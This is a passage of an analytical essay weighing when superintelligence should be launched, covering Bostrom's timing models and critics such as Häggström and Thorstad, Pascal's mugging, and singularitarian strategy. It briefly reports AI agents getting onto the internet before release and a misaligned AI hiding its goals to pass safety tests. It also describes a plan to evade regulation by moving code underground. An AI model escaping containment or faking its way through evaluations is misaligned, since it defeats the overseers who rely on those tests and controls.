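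The recommendation depends on the burst of progress, whose size Bostrom chose as an illustration. Researchers plausibly learn more from a real system than from its predecessors. But Bostrom also assumes that nothing terrible can happen before launch, and the OpenAI agents that got onto the internet in 2026 show that a system can cause harm before anyone decides to release it. That risk gives developers less reason to hurry to the point where a system is ready to launch.

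Safety tests help people decide when to end the pause. In Bostrom's model, a system with a 20% risk of causing a catastrophe has a 20% chance of failing each test, and one with an 80% risk has an 80% chance. If researchers think these two possibilities are equally likely, they estimate the overall risk at 50%. A pass lowers that estimate to 32%, and a failure raises it to 68%. They can then launch sooner after good results and wait longer after bad ones. Tests lengthened the average pause from 3.9 to 5.1 years in one scenario and shortened it from 6.3 to 4.2 years in another, depending on how quickly safety improved later on.

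These tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result, as Bostrom acknowledges. The results also have to be reliable. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence may understand its situation well enough to hide its goals, and he cites growing evidence that current models are starting to develop such awareness. A system that behaves well only because it recognises a test could pass every time, giving people false confidence in its safety.

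### Priority for the worst off

In the simple model, older people have reason to want an earlier launch than younger people. If the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, someone with ten years left to live should want, for their own sake, to launch within about four months, while someone with seventy years left should want to wait about fourteen years. People who are poor or in constant pain also have reason to accept more risk, since they have less to lose and more to gain.

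Many philosophers think that helping the worst off is especially important, even when the same help would do as much good for someone else. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, because the old and the sick can't wait for better odds. He thinks that the poor probably have fewer years left on average than the rich, because people in poor countries die younger. This is his answer to the objection that poor countries have young populations, who could wait longer.

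On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but living far beyond it adds little. This would favour launching superintelligence later, because the young could lose years they have not yet had. Bostrom suspects the view seems attractive mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. They evidently still valued their time, though this doesn't show that they would have gambled it for a chance of living for centuries.

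The argument from priority also assumes that the worst off would share in the benefits. If new treatments reached rich countries decades before poor ones, the poor would face the full risk of an early launch and get much less in return.

### Future generations and moral uncertainty

Häggström finds it striking that Bostrom, who did so much to make people care about future generations, left them out of the paper. Bostrom says openly that the paper considers only existing people, but Häggström calls this a "deniability clause". He suspects readers will take the paper as support for racing ahead, while Bostrom can say he was only exploring one point of view. He also thinks researchers are responsible for what they publish now and what they put off.

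In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he regards the person-affecting view as a possible part of a more complicated ethics, not as the whole truth. He thinks philosophers can make progress by studying one part at a time. The paper says its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

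Bostrom's method of working out what follows from an assumption is respectable, and he used it in 2003 on the assumption that future people count. But Häggström is right that his later paper invites misuse. It says flatly that surgery is the right comparison and Russian roulette the wrong one. That is true only if future generations don't count, because extinction would prevent them from existing and a patient's death in surgery would not.

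One reader suggested applying the same reasoning to earlier generations. Suppose that in 1700 someone had discovered a potion with a 10% chance of letting everyone live for 1,400 years and a 90% chance of killing everyone. Under the launch-or-never rule, people should have drunk it. Most of us are presumably glad that they never had the option. A strict defender of the person-affecting view can answer that if they had drunk it and died, we would not have existed to mind. This answer is consistent, but it will persuade only people who already find the view attractive.

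Even a modest concern for future people can make a large difference to how long it seems best to wait. In the first table, waiting twenty years instead of nine reduces life expectancy by about a tenth, from 910 years to 813, and cuts the risk of extinction from 19% to 6%. Bostrom suggests that people who are unsure about ethics might imagine a "moral parliament", in which each theory has seats according to how plausible it seems. Members who cared about future generations would gain a great deal from the extra years, while those who cared only about existing people would lose fairly little, so they would probably agree on a longer wait than the paper recommends.

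### Preferences and consent

Other objections apply even if only living people count. The model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* measures their interests by how long and how well they live. Readers mentioned also wanting their children to be happy, wanting the world not to end and wanting to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that people care about their ageing parents too, which is a reason to hurry, and that AI could explain the world better than anyone does now. He conceded that the wish for the world not to end belongs in an analysis he hadn't done. That wish may be the most important of the three, since many people would rather the world carried on after their death than ended with them.

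Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of extinction in return for living to 1,000. He adds that Bostrom's model sometimes recommends launching immediately at a risk of 95%. It does so only if safety never improves, but his general objection still holds. Someone could argue that people would want the gamble if they thought about it clearly, and a few probably would. Häggström considers it paternalistic to impose such a gamble on people on the grounds that it is in their interest.

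He would therefore require informed consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which he thinks might go too far, so he proposes a solid majority of the world's population as a minimum. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. When a reader complained that the surgery comparison left out the patient's wishes, Bostrom replied that a patient makes the final decision but can still use an analysis of the odds. He also expected the processes that decide the outcome to be less than ideally legitimate, and thought it useful to know which way to nudge them.

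Anyone planning to launch a superintelligence faces a serious problem of consent. A heart patient risks only his own life, while the builders of a superintelligence would risk everyone's. A majority vote would not fully solve this, because the minority would face the same danger without agreeing to it. Accelerationists can reply that a ban also overrides people who never agreed to it, such as a dying woman who would gladly take the risk. Since any decision will override someone, there is a strong case for letting the public decide and a much weaker one for leaving the decision to a few companies.

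### Killing most people to save a few

Bostrom mentions in a footnote that the risk in his model can also mean the share of humanity that dies. A critic could then imagine a machine that would kill 96% of people, chosen at random, and let the other 4% live for 1,400 years. The average lifespan would be 56 years, which is more than 40, so the launch-or-never rule favours switching it on, even though nearly everyone would call this mass murder.

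The offer is even better in one respect than a launch with a 96% risk of extinction. It would leave about 320 million survivors, who could have children and rebuild, while a failed launch would leave nobody. So anyone who would accept the launch and cares even slightly about humanity's future seems to have no good reason to refuse the machine.

Bostrom has replied that his simplest model was never meant to show that such a risk is acceptable, and that it leaves out how years of life are distributed. Although the lottery would give everyone the same chance, some people would end up with 1,400 years and others with none. He also thinks there may be a moral difference between killing people and letting a technology develop.

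These are good reasons to reject the machine, but they also weaken the case for an early launch. If it matters how life is shared out, and if killing people is worse than letting them die, then adding up years of life is not enough to justify launching early. The builders of a superintelligence that kills everyone are also more like people who cause deaths than people who fail to prevent them, even if they don't intend the deaths. A driver who kills pedestrians while speeding a patient to hospital doesn't intend their deaths either, but still causes them.

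### Models that count future people

Most earlier models of AI timing gave less weight to people who die during the delay. Bostrom cites a simple one that Binder published in 2021. Its aim is to get humanity safely past the arrival of superintelligence, regardless of who is alive by then. Waiting makes the launch safer, but each year brings a small chance that something else will destroy humanity first. Under this model, the best time to launch is when the proportional increase in the chance of success from waiting another year has fallen to the yearly risk from other causes.

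If the risk from AI is again 50% and falls by 10% a year, and other dangers have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year, people should wait until the risk from AI is just under 1%. That takes 38 years, compared with nine in Bostrom's simple model. The main difference between these almost identical calculations is that Bostrom used a person's yearly risk of death, which he put at 2.5%, and Binder's model uses humanity's yearly risk of extinction, which is probably far smaller. Someone who put that risk at 1% a year, perhaps because they expected engineered pandemics, should wait only about 17 years.

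Caring about future generations doesn't mean waiting ten million years. Gaining one percentage point of safety might justify a delay that long, but after 38 years less than one point is left to gain.

Another model that Bostrom cites (Aschenbrenner 2020) gives even people who care about the distant future a reason to hurry. Aschenbrenner suggests that humanity is already advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth might raise the danger for a while but get people through this period sooner. The argument works for dangers that people face every year until they can afford better defences. It is much less convincing if the main danger comes from the arrival of superintelligence, because hurrying would bring that danger closer and leave less time to prepare.

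In *The AI Dilemma*, Houlden (2024) summarises a model by the economist Charles Jones that weighs extinction against wealth. People can switch on an AI that makes the economy grow unusually fast but carries a fixed risk of extinction each year, and they must decide when to switch it off. Suppose incomes grow by 10% a year, the yearly risk is 1%, and people initially value a year of life at six times their annual income. If every doubling of income makes them better off by the same amount, that multiple rises by 0.1 each year. They should stop when it reaches 10, because the 1% risk of extinction then cancels the gain from another year of growth. That takes 40 years, during which they run a one in three risk of extinction.

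The answer changes a lot if money matters less to people as they get richer. If each doubling of income benefits people only half as much as the one before, they should switch the AI off after about four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%. Bostrom notes that people in Jones's model will tolerate much more risk if AI also helps them live longer. Someone already comfortable therefore has little reason to risk extinction for a higher income, and the case for haste depends mostly on whether AI will extend people's lives.

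In all these models, someone can choose the launch date for everybody. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan studies what happens when rival states choose separately. Investors should usually wait when an investment is very uncertain, yet the United States and China are speeding up their spending on AI while acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe. Tan explains this as a race in which each side wants to act before the other. In such a race, a country that waits for AI to become safer may gain little by waiting. If it plans to wait nine years but its rival launches after two, everyone in both countries faces a risk of about 40%, instead of the 19% they would have faced after nine years.

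## Whether one person's effort can change the outcome

Models of the best date to launch a superintelligence assume that somebody can choose the date, but hardly anyone can. And if a singularity is certain to come, it is not obvious what is left for an activist to do. Yet several of the people who did most to spread the idea of a singularity thought it inevitable, or nearly so, and still saw work for people to do.

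### If it will happen anyway

Vinge (1993) expected competition to defeat any ban, but he still thought people could influence how a singularity started. He proposed intelligence amplification, which means using computers to make people more capable instead of building machines that think alone. Some of the projects he suggested were small enough for a few programmers, such as letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, or designing decision software that takes guidance from its user as well as giving it.

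Vinge's own reasoning implies limits on what such projects can achieve. He argued that any rules strict enough to restrain a superhuman mind would make it less capable, so competition would favour unrestrained versions. The same competition would favour machines over human-computer teams as soon as the machines did better alone. In chess, a strong player with a computer could still beat a computer playing alone for some years after computers overtook the best human players, but people now add almost nothing.

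Kurzweil told the online magazine Edge in 2001 that ever faster progress is "part of our destiny and part of the destiny of evolution". He dismissed the thought of stopping it as misplaced fondness for what human beings used to be. This leaves individuals a modest role, since they can make good or bad use of progress but don't create it. Kurzweil compared inventing to surfing, because an inventor has to catch a wave at the right time. He said most inventors fail because the market isn't ready, not because their devices don't work.

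Under the principle of Ultratechnology, Yudkowsky distinguished between things that are fated to happen whatever people do and things that happen because people make them happen. He put the singularity in the second group, and asked anyone who thought it morally inevitable to keep quiet about it. But he also believed that somebody would create a superintelligence sooner or later if humanity survived. He thought activists could make a difference mainly to whether it came before a war that killed everyone.

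An election can be certain to take place in November while its winner is still undecided. In the same way, even if superintelligence is sure to arrive, people may be able to affect when it arrives (2030 or 2060, for example), what goals it has and who controls it. An activist's effort can matter if even one of these is still open. However, the pressures that make the arrival certain may also determine all three. For example, competition strong enough to defeat every ban may also defeat most safety rules.

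### When belief in inevitability fulfils itself

In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists." Strong transformationalists are sure that it will, while weak ones think it likely. Fisher and Severini count Vinge and Kurzweil as strong, along with Sam Altman, who wrote in 2021 of an "unstoppable" technological future. They count Bostrom as weak because he said only that superintelligence would probably come if current trends continued and the technology proved feasible.

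The difference matters because certainty is much harder to justify. A strong transformationalist has to be sure that machines can be intelligent, that past patterns will hold over the long term, and that progress will stay exponential. An early example was the American historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the growth of coal production and predicted in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

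Even the weak belief, that a singularity is likely, may come partly from the strong belief that it is inevitable. In 2014 Bostrom relied on surveys of experts, but Fisher and Severini point out that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the people who organised the surveys. The results may partly reflect how far singularitarian ideas had already spread. The evidence from 2026 that AI is speeding up AI research is a better reason to think a singularity likely, though not inevitable.

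Fisher and Severini's most important claim for activists is that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was. They reason that companies and governments that think AGI is inevitable want to be the first to have it. They infer this from Vinge's account of competition and don't trace particular decisions, so the claim is a plausible hypothesis more than a finding.

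A belief can be self-fulfilling. If enough customers think that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. But this can only happen if the event depends on what people do, if the belief makes them do it, and if the believers have enough money or power. The event must also be possible. Alchemists believed for centuries that they could turn lead into gold, but they failed because their methods couldn't change one element into another.

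Depending on the rewards, two AI companies might race only because each expects the other to. Suppose that each gains 10 if both hold back, because they then have time to make their systems safe, and 4 if both race. A company that races alone gains 8, and one that holds back alone gains nothing. A company that thinks its rival will race with probability *p* can expect 4*p* + 8(1 − *p*) from racing and 10(1 − *p*) from holding back, so it should race if *p* is above one third. An activist who convinced each company that the other would hold back could therefore end the race.

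Now suppose that racing alone is worth 12 instead of 8. Each company then does better by racing, whatever it believes its rival will do, so reassuring it about the rival won't stop it. An activist would have to change the rewards, for instance through a law with heavy penalties. Vinge's description of competition fits this second set of numbers, while Fisher and Severini's conclusion needs something closer to the first. Nobody knows the real rewards, and the companies may disagree about them.

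A prediction can also lead people to prevent what it predicts. If engineers predict a flood, the town may build a higher wall and stay dry. MIRI hopes that its warnings will work like this. But a warning that superintelligence is coming soon may reach investors as well as regulators, and the person who gives it can't control which of them acts on it.

### Sources of leverage

Activists often think a little effort can have a very large effect, partly because few people work on the problem. Suppose building a superintelligence takes 500 person-years of work, so fifty researchers would finish it in ten years. A fifty-first would bring the date forward by about ten weeks. If it takes 500,000 person-years and 50,000 researchers are working on it, one more would bring the date forward by less than two hours.

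Even such a small effect can matter, given the stakes. About 11,000 people die in those two hours, so the argument from the daily death toll still applies if researchers are interchangeable and nothing else, such as a chip shortage, delays the work.

Safety work has had a similar advantage in being neglected. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *The case for reducing existential risks*, suggests that civilisation's first priority should be to survive, and says people seldom discuss this. In 2000 almost nobody worked on alignment, so a single researcher could hope to open up whole areas of the field. Now that hundreds do, a newcomer probably adds less, though there is also much more to study. Neglect does not always mean there is an opportunity, since some problems, such as building a perpetual motion machine, are neglected because they cannot be solved.

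Early choices may also last. In 1787 a few dozen delegates in Philadelphia agreed to give every American state two senators, and the smallest states still have as many as the largest. If Yudkowsky is right that a superintelligence would protect its goals from change, the people who set those goals would have far more lasting influence than the delegates did. But most early choices don't last. The AI designs Yudkowsky sketched around 2000 have little to do with the language models of 2026. An activist who works early has more chances to influence the outcome but knows less about which choices will matter.

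### The principle of Independence

People who share a goal are often tempted to leave the work to others. Yudkowsky tried to prevent this with the principle of Independence, under which each singularitarian treats the singularity as a personal goal and would keep working towards it even if all the others died. He described an organisation of a thousand people as a kind of shared delusion that might be useful but has no moral authority over its members.

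Yudkowsky gave an example in which Alice has money, Bob has a plan and Carol has the skill to write an AI. Alice gives Bob a million dollars, and he hires Carol. In Yudkowsky's view, Bob owes Alice no gratitude and Carol owes Bob no obedience, because all three are using one another to reach a goal each already had. He admitted that the principle might reflect his own philosophy more than other people's, and that it was not yet clear how well it would work.

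The principle is a good argument against laziness, but it can mislead people about how much difference they make. If the money, the plan and the skill are all essential, Alice, Bob and Carol can each truthfully say that the project would have failed without them. But they can't each count all of its benefits when their contributions are added together, because a project that saves 300 lives would then appear to have saved 900. If another programmer would have taken Carol's job and done it almost as well, Carol has changed very little by taking it.

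Independence is also dangerous when one person's mistake can harm everyone. Suppose ten groups could each release an AI that would be disastrous, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe. If every group follows its own judgment, there is a 65% chance that at least one will release it. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. The remedy is to take other groups' doubts seriously before acting, which is hard for people who don't think they need permission.

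### A millionth of a percentage point

Bostrom made the best-known calculation of how much a tiny effect could be worth in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He left out space travel and digital minds, and assumed that a billion people would live on Earth at any time for another billion years. If each of them lives for a century, that makes 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, then saves

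10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸

expected lives, or a hundred million. Someone who achieved this in a career of 80,000 hours would save 1,250 lives an hour. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that it costs about $5,000 to save a life with malaria nets, so matching that career would take $500 billion.

The multiplication is correct, but Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that it is misleading. Bostrom's reduction has to raise humanity's chance of surviving the whole billion years, or ten million centuries. For even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to keep its risk of extinction below about two in a million per century. Many people who worry about extinction put the risk for this century at 15–20%. Someone alive today may be able to reduce this century's risk, but has much less influence over what happens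 a million centuries from now.

If the risk stays high, most of the 10¹⁶ people will never live, whatever anyone does this century. The table shows the value of a reduction of 10⁻⁸ in this century's risk, calculated with Thorstad's formula and keeping Bostrom's population of a billion.

| Risk of extinction per century after this one | Expected lives, from this century on, if humanity survives it | Expected lives saved |
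|---|---|---|
| None for a billion years | 10¹⁶ | 100 million |
| 0.1% | 1 trillion | 10,000 |
| 1% | 100 billion | 1,000 |
| 20% | 5 billion | 50 |

Saving fifty lives over a career is worthwhile, but a donor could save as many by giving $250,000 to charities GiveWell recommends.

Thorstad (2022) concludes in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that if every century is equally dangerous and equally valuable, eliminating this century's risk is worth only one extra century of human life, whether the risk was 20% or 2%. A higher risk means there is more to eliminate, but it also shortens the future people can expect after this century, and the two effects cancel out. Activists who stress how dangerous the world is may therefore weaken their own case for the importance of the far future.

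This result may not hold if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.01%, reducing this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, is worth 160 centuries of human life. But if the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the same reduction is worth only three centuries of life, and if it lasts fifty, about a tenth of a century.

Thorstad doubts that the danger will fall so far so soon. Settling other planets, for example, would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but the philosopher Toby Ord estimates the existential risk from all natural causes this century at one in ten thousand, compared with one in six from all causes. Most of the danger comes from technology, which settlers would take with them.

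Thorstad deliberately left out the possibility that AI might end the dangerous period. Singularitarians expect it to, so his argument is weaker against them than against people who worry mainly about pandemics. But their view requires a superintelligence that not only treats people well but also keeps them safe for thousands of centuries, and nobody has evidence that one would.

The future may also contain fewer people than Bostrom supposed. Thorstad cites a projection by two demographers that if women have 1.66 children on average, no more than twenty to thirty billion people will be born from now on. In that case, Bostrom's reduction would save at most 300 people. Activists may reply that longer lives or digital minds would make the future population larger than projected, but its size would then again depend on a successful singularity.

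### Pascal's mugging

Philosophers have a standard warning about calculations like Bostrom's, which multiply a small probability by a huge benefit. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill an unimaginable number of people. The threat is almost certainly false, but the number is so large that multiplying it by the tiny chance that the threat is true still gives an expected death toll that far outweighs five dollars.

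*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun tries to bargain for the wallet of the philosopher Blaise Pascal. He promises to return the next day with ten times the money in it. Pascal thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that he will, and refuses. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the money. Pascal sensibly refuses again, because the mugger is even less likely to keep a bigger promise.

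Then the mugger claims to have magic powers. Pascal puts the chance that he has them, and will use them to keep any promise he makes, at one in ten quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger promises him a thousand quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days. Pascal's expected gain is 100 happy days, and he would give up one. He can't find a mistake in the calculation, so he hands over the wallet.

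Pascal's error was to fix the probability before he heard the offer. He already knew that bigger promises are less credible, and he should have applied this to the claim of magic as well. This is a good practical rule, but it doesn't completely solve the problem, because the probability may not fall as fast as the promise grows. Yudkowsky would not have paid, but he admitted that he could not satisfactorily explain why.

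According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a "leverage penalty". Roughly, if a vast number of people exist, very few of them can be in a position to decide what happens to all the rest. Anyone who seems to be in that position should therefore lower the probability that they really are, in proportion to the number of people affected. If 10¹⁶ people are still to come, they outnumber the eight billion alive today by more than a million to one, so such a penalty would reduce Bostrom's figure of a hundred million lives to a small fraction of that number.

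Yudkowsky objected that such a penalty could make people dismiss likely dangers. He has a point, since an astronomer who sees an asteroid heading for Earth shouldn't doubt her telescope just because so many lives are at stake. People know from ordinary evidence that they live early in any long human future, whereas Pascal has only the mugger's word.

In Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a mugger in a pub asks for a pint of beer. He appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future and to the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it, which makes his argument harder to dismiss than a claim to magical powers. But if a minute chance of saving 10¹⁶ lives is reason enough to become an activist, it may also be reason enough to buy a stranger a beer, and the same argument could justify nearly anything else.

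### Larger probabilities

Many activists say that the *Pascal's mugging* objection doesn't apply to them because the probabilities they have in mind are not tiny. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term, people misuse it for any case with high stakes, even when the probability is substantial. Ord's estimate of existential risk is one in six, and attendees at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100. Yudkowsky, who coined the term, has said that people who work on extinction risk should not argue from tiny probabilities, because better options are available.

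However, the risk of catastrophe can be high even when one person has almost no chance of preventing it. If 10,000 activists together could reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point, each would reduce it by an average of one in a million. That is far below Ord's one in six, but it is still ten billion times the probability Pascal assigned to the mugger keeping his promise.

People often act on probabilities of this size. Drivers wear seat belts on short trips that have less than a one-in-a-million chance of killing them. The Forum's entry compares existential-risk work with voting. In 2012, Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. If electing the better candidate would benefit each of 300 million Americans by $100, a vote for that candidate has an expected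 value of $500 to the country.

An activist who reduces the risk of extinction by one in a million saves, in expectation, 8,000 of the eight billion people alive now. This argument doesn't need trillions of future people, so it avoids Thorstad's objections about the far future as well as the mugging. But it depends on the figure of one percentage point, which I chose for illustration and which nobody can check. Voters can look at past elections to see how often they are close, but there are no past superintelligences for activists to look at. If the true figure is a thousandth of a percentage point, each activist saves eight people in expectation.

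### Fanaticism about tiny probabilities

Some people have only a tiny chance of making a difference, and philosophers disagree about whether people should act on such chances. Fanaticism, in the technical sense, is the view that a tiny chance of a good enough outcome is better than any modest good that is certain. This view is hard to reject, even though it sounds absurd.

In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time. He then keeps offering new tickets, each giving ten times as many years as the last, with 99.9% of its chance of working. Each trade seems as good as the one before. But after 10,000 trades the ticket has about one chance in 22,000 of working, and after 50,000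 it has less than one in a sextillion (10²¹), so the person has almost certainly given up a year of life for nothing.

Someone who accepts every trade is a fanatic. Avoiding this means refusing a trade at some point, no matter how much it would improve the prize, because it lowers the chance of winning by a thousandth. The only other option is to say that each ticket is better than the one before it but the last is not better than the first, which makes it hard to say what "better" means.

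Hayden Wilkinson's case in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) rests partly on what opponents of fanaticism have to accept. One way to avoid fanaticism is to set an upper limit on how good the world can be, so that extra happy lives add less and less value. But then the value of saving people today depends on how many happy people have already lived, and a philanthropist might have to find out how many lived in ancient Egypt before deciding where to give her money.

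Still, most people would find it easier to accept an odd theory about ancient Egypt than to hand their savings to a mugger. The paradox shows that every option has implausible implications, but it doesn't show that those of fanaticism are the easiest to accept. An activist whose case depends on one chance in a quadrillion is therefore relying on a disputed theory of choice, and can't reasonably accuse everyone who doesn't join of getting the arithmetic wrong.

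### Not knowing which way the effect goes

One person's small effect on a huge outcome might be harmful. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves argues that people can ignore some unknown long-run effects when deciding how to act. For example, a man who helps a stranger across the road delays a few drivers, which may change when they conceive their children and so which children are born. One of those children might become a tyrant or cure a disease. The man has no reason to think either is more likely, so he can ignore both possibilities and help the stranger.

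Uncertainty about an action's effects is a greater problem when people have reasons to expect both good and bad effects and don't know how to weigh them. Someone who publicises the power of AI may persuade governments to regulate it or investors to fund it. Someone who makes AI systems easier to control may prevent a disaster or help companies sell those systems sooner. These effects are not random, so the activist can't assume that they cancel out.

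With stakes as large as Bostrom's, a slight misjudgment can mean doing great harm in expectation instead of great good. Suppose a career will change the risk of extinction by 10⁻⁸, either up or down. It saves two million lives in expectation if it has a 51% chance of lowering the risk, but loses two million if that chance is 49%. Nobody can judge the effects of a career on the distant future to within two percentage points.

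Greaves's problem also affects people who fight malaria, since saving children changes the size of later populations and much else. But anyone who pays for malaria nets can be fairly sure that the nets will save some children's lives. AI activists can look for work with similarly clear benefits, such as finding a dangerous flaw in a system that people already use. They can also favor reversible steps.

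Yudkowsky's career suggests that one person can have a large effect without controlling its direction. In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been exaggerating, and he meant it as praise. Yudkowsky's call for a moratorium appeared the following month.

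## Choosing between building, persuading and stopping

People who agree that superintelligence is coming, that it might kill everyone and that their own work could affect the outcome can still disagree about what to do. Some join an AI company, hoping to build the technology more carefully than its rivals would, while others protest outside that company's office. In 2000 Yudkowsky firmly favored building superintelligence and had a plan to do it by a set deadline.

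### A seed AI by 2010

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky proposed to create a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person but could redesign itself to be more intelligent, then use that intelligence to redesign itself again. He set a target of 2010, and preferred 2005, because he thought AI had to arrive by then if it was to arrive before nanotechnological weapons did.

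He believed that no single project had the resources to write a mind, so he wanted the whole software industry to help. His institute would give away a programming language called Flare and an AI framework called Aicore. Companies would adopt them to make software cheaper to write and debug, and would improve them along the way. A small team would then build the seed AI and run it on rented supercomputers. He soon abandoned much of this plan. After founding the institute in July 2000, he added a note explaining that a private team might be able to build the AI without creating an industry first. His idea that AI should start with programming has held up better, since AI companies now use their models to help write the code for the next ones.

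He thought the institute could get started with a few thousand dollars for legal work and run one or two projects on $100,000 to $1 million. He thought that with $100 million to $1 billion it would definitely reach the singularity, and perhaps in time. Most of the money would have to come from rich people in Silicon Valley. He noted that even charities that ask the public for small donations typically get 80% of their funds from a few large donors.

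Rich donors might also want a say. Yudkowsky's "nightmare scenario" was a board of directors who had thought the singularity sounded exciting but became afraid when the AI was ready to run. He wanted the engineers to make the crucial decisions, rather than the board, a vote of singularitarians or even a vote of the whole planet. If the board interfered, the engineers could leave together and take the code with them. This would protect them from a foolish board, but nobody could then stop the engineers if they were making a mistake. Something similar happened at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman, nearly all the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days.

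The plan for public opinion was to tell programmers and technology tycoons the full story and everyone else a milder version at first. Yudkowsky guessed that it took at least a thousand readers to produce one helpful singularitarian. He preferred to reach the singularity without it ever becoming a political issue, but he doubted that the idea would go unnoticed for long. If governments tried to regulate AI, he was prepared to fight the rules and, if he lost, evade them. He suggested keeping copies of the work in several countries, moving the project to Australia or even China, and being ready to continue it anonymously underground.

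These precautions make sense for someone certain that delay will kill everyone, but they are alarming if the AI is the greater danger, because they would disable the institutions best placed to stop it. Anyone who now wants to regulate AI has to deal with developers who might behave as Yudkowsky planned to.

### The principle of Nonsuppression

Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to cause a worldwide war, yet he opposed banning or regulating it. The principle of Nonsuppression allows singularitarians to try to outrun a technology they fear, but not to try to stop others from developing it. Yudkowsky gave pragmatic, strategic, political and ethical reasons for the principle.

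His pragmatic argument against a ban was that if the democracies adopted one, they would leave the technology to rogue states and terrorists. He thought it reasonable to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, but suicidal to refuse to develop them while Hitler or Stalin might. The historical evidence partly supports him. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them. But nobody is known to have cloned a human being, although scientists cloned a sheep in 1996. Bans probably work best when breaking them brings little military or commercial advantage, which would make AI hard to ban effectively.

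Yudkowsky's strategic argument against sabotage rests on a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two sides each gain by attacking the other but both do better if neither attacks. For every person who loves AI and fears nanotechnology, he reasoned, somebody else loves nanotechnology and fears AI. If they sabotage each other, less thoughtful organisations will develop both. But this is a Prisoner's Dilemma only if each side would rather see both technologies succeed than both fail. Someone who expects the other side's technology to kill everyone doesn't have that preference, so the argument gives them no reason to hold back.

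Yudkowsky compared a political campaign against nanotechnology to dropping a match in a fireworks factory. He argued that fear of technology spreads, and that politicians who had learned to regulate nanotechnology would soon regulate AI too. He was probably right about this, but it will worry only people who want AI to stay unregulated.

Yudkowsky also objected to suppressing technologies on ethical grounds. He wrote that the end does not justify the means because the end so often fails to arrive, or proves worthless to the people it was supposed to help. He argued that human beings can't trust themselves to steer the future by force, and compared suppression to steering a car by shooting out its tyres. This is a good reason to distrust drastic action in general, but that includes creating a superintelligence, which may be harder to undo than a ban.

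He made an exception for opposing projects that deliberately moved against singularitarians or their technology. By 2023, when he called for a worldwide moratorium, he was asking governments to do almost exactly what the principle forbade. He could have argued that anyone building a machine likely to kill him had moved against him first, but then the exception would cover every technology that anyone seriously fears.

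### Building it first because others will

If nobody can stop a dangerous technology, careful people may decide that they should be the ones to build it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Somebody will build superintelligence soon, whatever careful people do.
2. Whoever builds it first will largely determine what happens next.
3. Careful people would run a lower risk of catastrophe than whoever would otherwise be first.
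4. By joining the race, they would not add more risk than their care removes.
5. So careful people should try to build it first.

Suppose the existing developers would run a 30% risk of catastrophe and a careful newcomer would run a 15% risk. If the newcomer has a one in three chance of finishing first, joining the race lowers the overall risk from 30% to 25%. But joining also puts pressure on the others to hurry. If this adds six percentage points to everyone's risk, the total rises to 31%, slightly higher than if the newcomer had stayed out.

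Most people who start an AI company probably think they are more careful than their rivals. If five founders join the race because each believes their company is the safest, at least four are wrong, and all five have added to the competition. A founder who finds this argument for joining convincing should therefore ask how many less careful people would find it equally convincing.

Finishing first may also achieve less than the argument assumes. If a careful company builds a safe superintelligence in March and a careless company builds a dangerous one in June, the careful company still has to protect the world from the dangerous system. It might do this by providing better defences or by persuading a government to act. Otherwise it would have to use its AI to stop its competitors by force, which few people would want a private company to do.

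### How the AI companies began

Singularitarians helped start the present race. Shane Legg, who had warned Yudkowsky in 2008 that a group insisting on safety would lose, met the investor Peter Thiel through the Singularity Summit in 2010. Thiel, who had also funded Yudkowsky's institute, became the first major investor in DeepMind. Google bought the company in 2014. The following year, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI that December. Amodei worked there before he and several colleagues left and founded Anthropic in 2021.

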